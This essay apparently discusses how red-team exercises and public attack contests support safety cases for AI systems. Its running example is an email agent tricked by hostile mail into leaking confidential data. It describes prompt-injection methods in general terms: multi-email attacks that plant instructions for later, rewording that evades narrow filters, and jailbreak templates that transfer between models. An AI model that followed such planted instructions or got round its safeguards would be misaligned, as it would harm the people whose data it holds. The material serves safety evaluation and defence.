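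With results from both challenges, the company now freezes the winning agent in its final configuration and fills the gaps one at a time. It starts with the checking program because the other results depend on it. Engineers plant 50 leaks in a test log, many of them paraphrased or translated, and the program detects 45. The 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 80%, which is barely enough to support the claim.

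Because the checker may miss a fifth of leaks, the company needs about 37,500 clean requests to support a leak rate below one in 10,000, up from 30,000 with a perfect checker. The sales department would take about seven years to make that many requests, so the company has to borrow requests from other departments or generate them. However many of these it tests, it still has to argue that they resemble the real ones.

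The company pays 30 skilled testers to attack the agent with hostile mail for 40 hours each. None succeeds, which supports a figure just below one in ten. The testing would cost $150,000 at the $125 an hour that Schneier assumed in 1998.

The testers also attack a separate copy with 20 planted leaks. They find all 12 that a single email can trigger, but only four of the eight that need two or more emails, in which an early email leaves an instruction and a later one sets it off. If the company had thought there was a 30% chance of a real multi-email leak, a search that detects half of such leaks and finds none lowers this only to about 18%. The company could pay for more testing of these attacks or clear the agent's memory after every email. Clearing the memory would probably be safer, but it would change the system that the 30 people had tested.

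Planted failures can also test how staff respond. The company sends 20 fake confidential messages to an outside address it controls, and staff notice 19 within an hour. This is good evidence that staff would notice a real leak, but by then the message would already have been sent.

### Turning red-team hours into a risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops a much more detailed argument for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. The expected attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who would need more than two weeks to cause the harm.

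The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent a path to that harm. Members of a red team then try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer tracks how many requests each member has got answered as their time spent evading the safeguards increases. Real attackers would also lose time when the developer banned their accounts. Banning the red team would interrupt its search, so the developer tells members when a ban would have happened and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

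The central equation treats the safeguards as a delay:

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. p_pre is a novice's chance of success after a given time without the safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them.

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 60 answers, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team needed an additional 40 days to evade the safeguards and get those answers, the novice would need 60 days to reach the same 10% chance. The benefit of the safeguards depends on how many novices give up before then. If 40% would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards stop most of the novices who would otherwise have reached a 10% chance.

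The developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies this average by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds.

This gives effort a clear role in a safety case, which a count of unsuccessful attempts rarely has. The model also depends on numbers no red team can measure, such as how long someone who wants to cause a disaster will persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that the developer can choose each assumption so that errors overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

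They also require that red team members have proven skill, are offered large payments for success, have at least as many resources as a novice, and hold no shares in the company or have any similar reason to go easy on it. A public contest could meet most of these conditions, but the organisers would have to record each person's active hours, because a count of attempts, such as the 1.8 million in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, can't be put into E(r).

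The repair schedule looks like the weakest part of the example. In deployment, the developer repairs newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, but during the evaluation it also repairs them after every three answered requests. The red team therefore faces faster repairs than a real attacker would. The justification is an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the evaluation overstates the protection.

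A single shared jailbreak could suddenly reduce E(r) to almost nothing. The imaginary developer therefore keeps the red team working after release, possibly through a bug bounty, and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues describe the deadline as arbitrary, and say that the argument is hard to make when an attacker can cause serious harm with only a few requests.

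The email agent has that problem because one email can cause an irreversible leak in seconds. The company can't rely on repairing the agent within a month, or even on its staff noticing a leak within an hour. It needs a safeguard that acts before an email is sent, such as a ten-minute delay with a second check, and separate evidence that the check works.

### The US Defense Department's medical pilot

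The US Defense Department has used crowdsourced attacks explicitly for assurance. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a pilot with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, and announced the results in January 2025. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* describes the wider programme as a way to gather a lot of data from many kinds of people.

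More than 200 volunteers, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and advising on medical questions. They used fictional cases to avoid putting patients' records at risk. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), they produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

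The 800 findings support the claim that the models had problems worth investigating before any military hospital used them. People who write clinical notes are also well placed to recognise a bad summary. But the announcement does not give the number of attempts, a breakdown by model or severity, or the number of findings that reviewers confirmed. The findings could mean that one model was unusable and two were fairly good, or that all three made minor mistakes at the same rate. An assurance case for any one model would need the underlying records.

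The department also planned to use the results for a playbook that would help its other branches run similar exercises, and for a collection of test datasets for judging future products. Fox also reports the dataset plan in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. A dataset is easier to reuse than a crowd of clinicians, but one made up mainly of cases that these three models got wrong may be a poor way to compare them with a fourth.

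### How much weight auditors and standards give to attack tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, would give a short attack test modest weight. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, "limited assurance", typically takes a few weeks and includes private tests for dangerous capabilities and limited red-teaming. Auditors at this level have black-box access, but they can examine several versions of the model, switch its safety filters on and off, and see some non-public information. The next level takes months and adds deeper access to the system, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring.

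Under that scheme, a three-week public contest would provide only part of the evidence for the lowest level. This seems about right for a claim about a whole company, but it may be too harsh for a narrow claim such as the one about hostile mail. There, 30 skilled attackers could well provide better evidence than an auditor with a month and a broad scope.

HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* reports that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before an AI system's release, expects operators to test again before they deploy it, and encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard generously. Even if its reading is right, a requirement to test doesn't establish how much assurance a test that finds no failures provides.

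*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a US pilot in which NIST used model testing, red-teaming and field testing on seven applications submitted by five organisations. NIST (2025) combined experts' judgements with testers' impressions in what it calls measurement trees, which lead from individual results up to broader characteristics, much as an assurance case does. An average at the top of such a tree could hide a serious failure further down, so the company should treat a confirmed leak as a reason to stop, however good the other scores are.

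### Repair and retest

Suppose the 30 testers had found 12 ways to make the agent leak. The company repairs it, runs the 12 attacks again, and sees no leak. The repaired agent is a new system under test, so the 1,200 hours spent attacking the old one no longer count directly as evidence about it, and the retest covers only 12 emails.

It may not even show that those 12 no longer work, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an attack works half the time, an unrepaired agent will pass a single retest half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time. The company should therefore repeat each attack several times and, if possible, measure how often it worked before the repair.

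Engineers can also block the wording of an attack without fixing the weakness it exploits. If they block emails that contain the phrase "compliance archive", the same trick will probably work with "audit folder". One way to detect this is to give the engineers eight of the 12 attacks, then try the other four on the repaired agent. If any of the four still works, the repair was too narrow. If none does, the engineers probably fixed something general, though four is a small sample. Clymer and colleagues have a similar concern, and their hypothetical developer trains its safeguards on the red team's attacks only through the rapid repairs that the deployed assistant also gets.

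Small configuration changes can also affect how often attacks succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,449 attacks that had already succeeded on Kimi K2, 30% worked with the model's reasoning switched on and 35% with it off. A company that switched off reasoning to save money would have an agent with the same model name but somewhat less resistance to attack.

The evidence gets weaker as attackers learn, even if the agent never changes. CAISI argues that security evaluations have to evolve constantly for this reason. The assurance case should state when its evidence expires. For the email agent, that could be after three months, after any change to the model, tools or filters, or once someone publishes an attack that works on a similar agent. If another company supplies the model, the contract should require notice before the model changes.

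### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Organisers can turn the attacks from a contest into a standard retest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that, after Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automatic judge and kept up to five for each pairing of a model with a scenario. The resulting 4,700 attacks form the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. If all 22 models contributed, the maximum across the 44 scenarios was 44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840, so most pairings must have supplied all five.

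The 19 models tested on the benchmark violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario. With ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest, failed too.

Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on many others, and the same pattern appeared in the later competition. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were often vulnerable to the same attacks. One template, which needed only a new harmful request inserted each time, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

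This affects the company's argument in two ways. If the company uses one model to check another's outgoing mail, it should probably avoid two from the same developer, because a single email may get past both. An attacker may also be able to develop an attack on a different model, leaving no trace in the company's logs, and send only the finished version. Monitoring for many failed attempts wouldn't detect that attacker.

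The paper describes a plan to keep the leaderboard private and update it through later competitions, to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks and to prevent misuse. Both reasons are sensible. A developer with the 4,700 attacks could train a model to resist them without making it much safer against new ones. The paper also describes a planned public release of test cases, so it isn't clear how much will stay private.

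Failing the benchmark is more informative for an assurance case than passing it, because a failure shows that an existing attack works on this agent. An agent that passes has only been shown to resist attacks from early 2025, most of them written for other models.

### Tests built from other models' failures

A collection of attacks can also rank models unfairly. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Somebody builds a harder test from the 100 questions that A got wrong. On that test, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although they were equally accurate on the original 1,000. Even if B also got half of those 100 questions wrong, it would score 50%.

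Researchers studied this problem several years before there were contests for AI agents. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one model at a time to remove the easy questions from ordinary language tests, then measured 18 models on the remaining questions. In one test, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80% to 90%. After the strongest model filtered the questions, no model scored above 45%.

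The ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. A model usually dropped several places when it had done the filtering itself, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Some of these changes were probably noise, because the scores had clustered just above chance. The filter also kept more of the questions on which human judges had disagreed, so small differences between models could depend on doubtful answers.

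Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. The second and third rounds of one such test, ANLI, targeted RoBERTa-Large. That model later scored well below chance on those rounds, while most others scored near chance. Because only a few such tests were available, Phang and colleagues didn't draw strong conclusions.

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark reduces this bias by including nearly equal numbers of attacks that broke each of many models, and its stricter judge should have removed some doubtful cases. But a model that wasn't in the contest still has an advantage, because nobody selected an attack for having broken it.

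The prompt-injection competition gives some idea of how large this advantage might be. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks, of which 344 had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the other attacks must have worked on it too, which is still more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Selection therefore can't explain most of the difference, and Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these old attacks better. These results don't show how well it resists attacks designed for it.

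### Who chooses and who publishes

A sponsor can influence a result without altering any data, by choosing a strong version of the system, a narrow scope, or which findings to publish. Anthropic proposed the prompt-injection competition and advised on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. Both companies had models in the competition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate. Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is co-sponsoring a bounty that includes its own model, Beam.

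This doesn't show that anyone biased the results. Developers know how people use their agents, and contests need funding. Including several rivals in one contest also provides some protection, because each has a reason to object to rules that favour another. A company that sponsors a contest on its own system alone has no such check, so it should let an outsider set the scope and judge the reports.

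Sponsors have several reasons for secrecy. Published attacks can help criminals and let developers train on the test, and companies may not want to reveal unreleased models. In the military medical pilot, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers during the test, but a weaker one to withhold them afterwards, when a hospital might want to know whether it uses one of the three models.

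Organisers can give different readers different amounts of detail. Dziemian and colleagues sent each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave UK AISI and CAISI the full data, and published the software for running the tests and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. This seems a reasonable compromise because the two institutes can check the results, although they weren't fully independent, since both had commented on the contest's scoring and scenarios.

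A developer can keep attacks secret and still report on the test. The email company could withhold the text of every successful email but publish the version tested, the scope, the hours worked, the number of leaks of each kind, who judged them, and what it repaired.

The people meant to benefit may have other questions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks who gets to define a problem and whether the public is being protected or used as a resource. In the case of the email agent, a customer whose contract is in the mailbox has more to lose from some leaks than the company does, but has no say in what counts as confidential.

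Sometimes the report on a challenge is never published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise under NIST's ARIA programme. They found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group's report on the vulnerabilities never came out, and hinted that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason. That explanation is unconfirmed, but the missing report is a problem whatever the cause.

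If organisers can withhold bad results, a reader who finds only good ones can't tell whether the systems are strong or the failures went unpublished. Organisers can prevent this by committing, before anyone attacks the system, to publish at least a summary by a fixed date whatever the outcome. The email company could include a duty to publish, like the one in Swiss e-voting law, in its contest rules, and cite both the rules and the summary in its assurance case.
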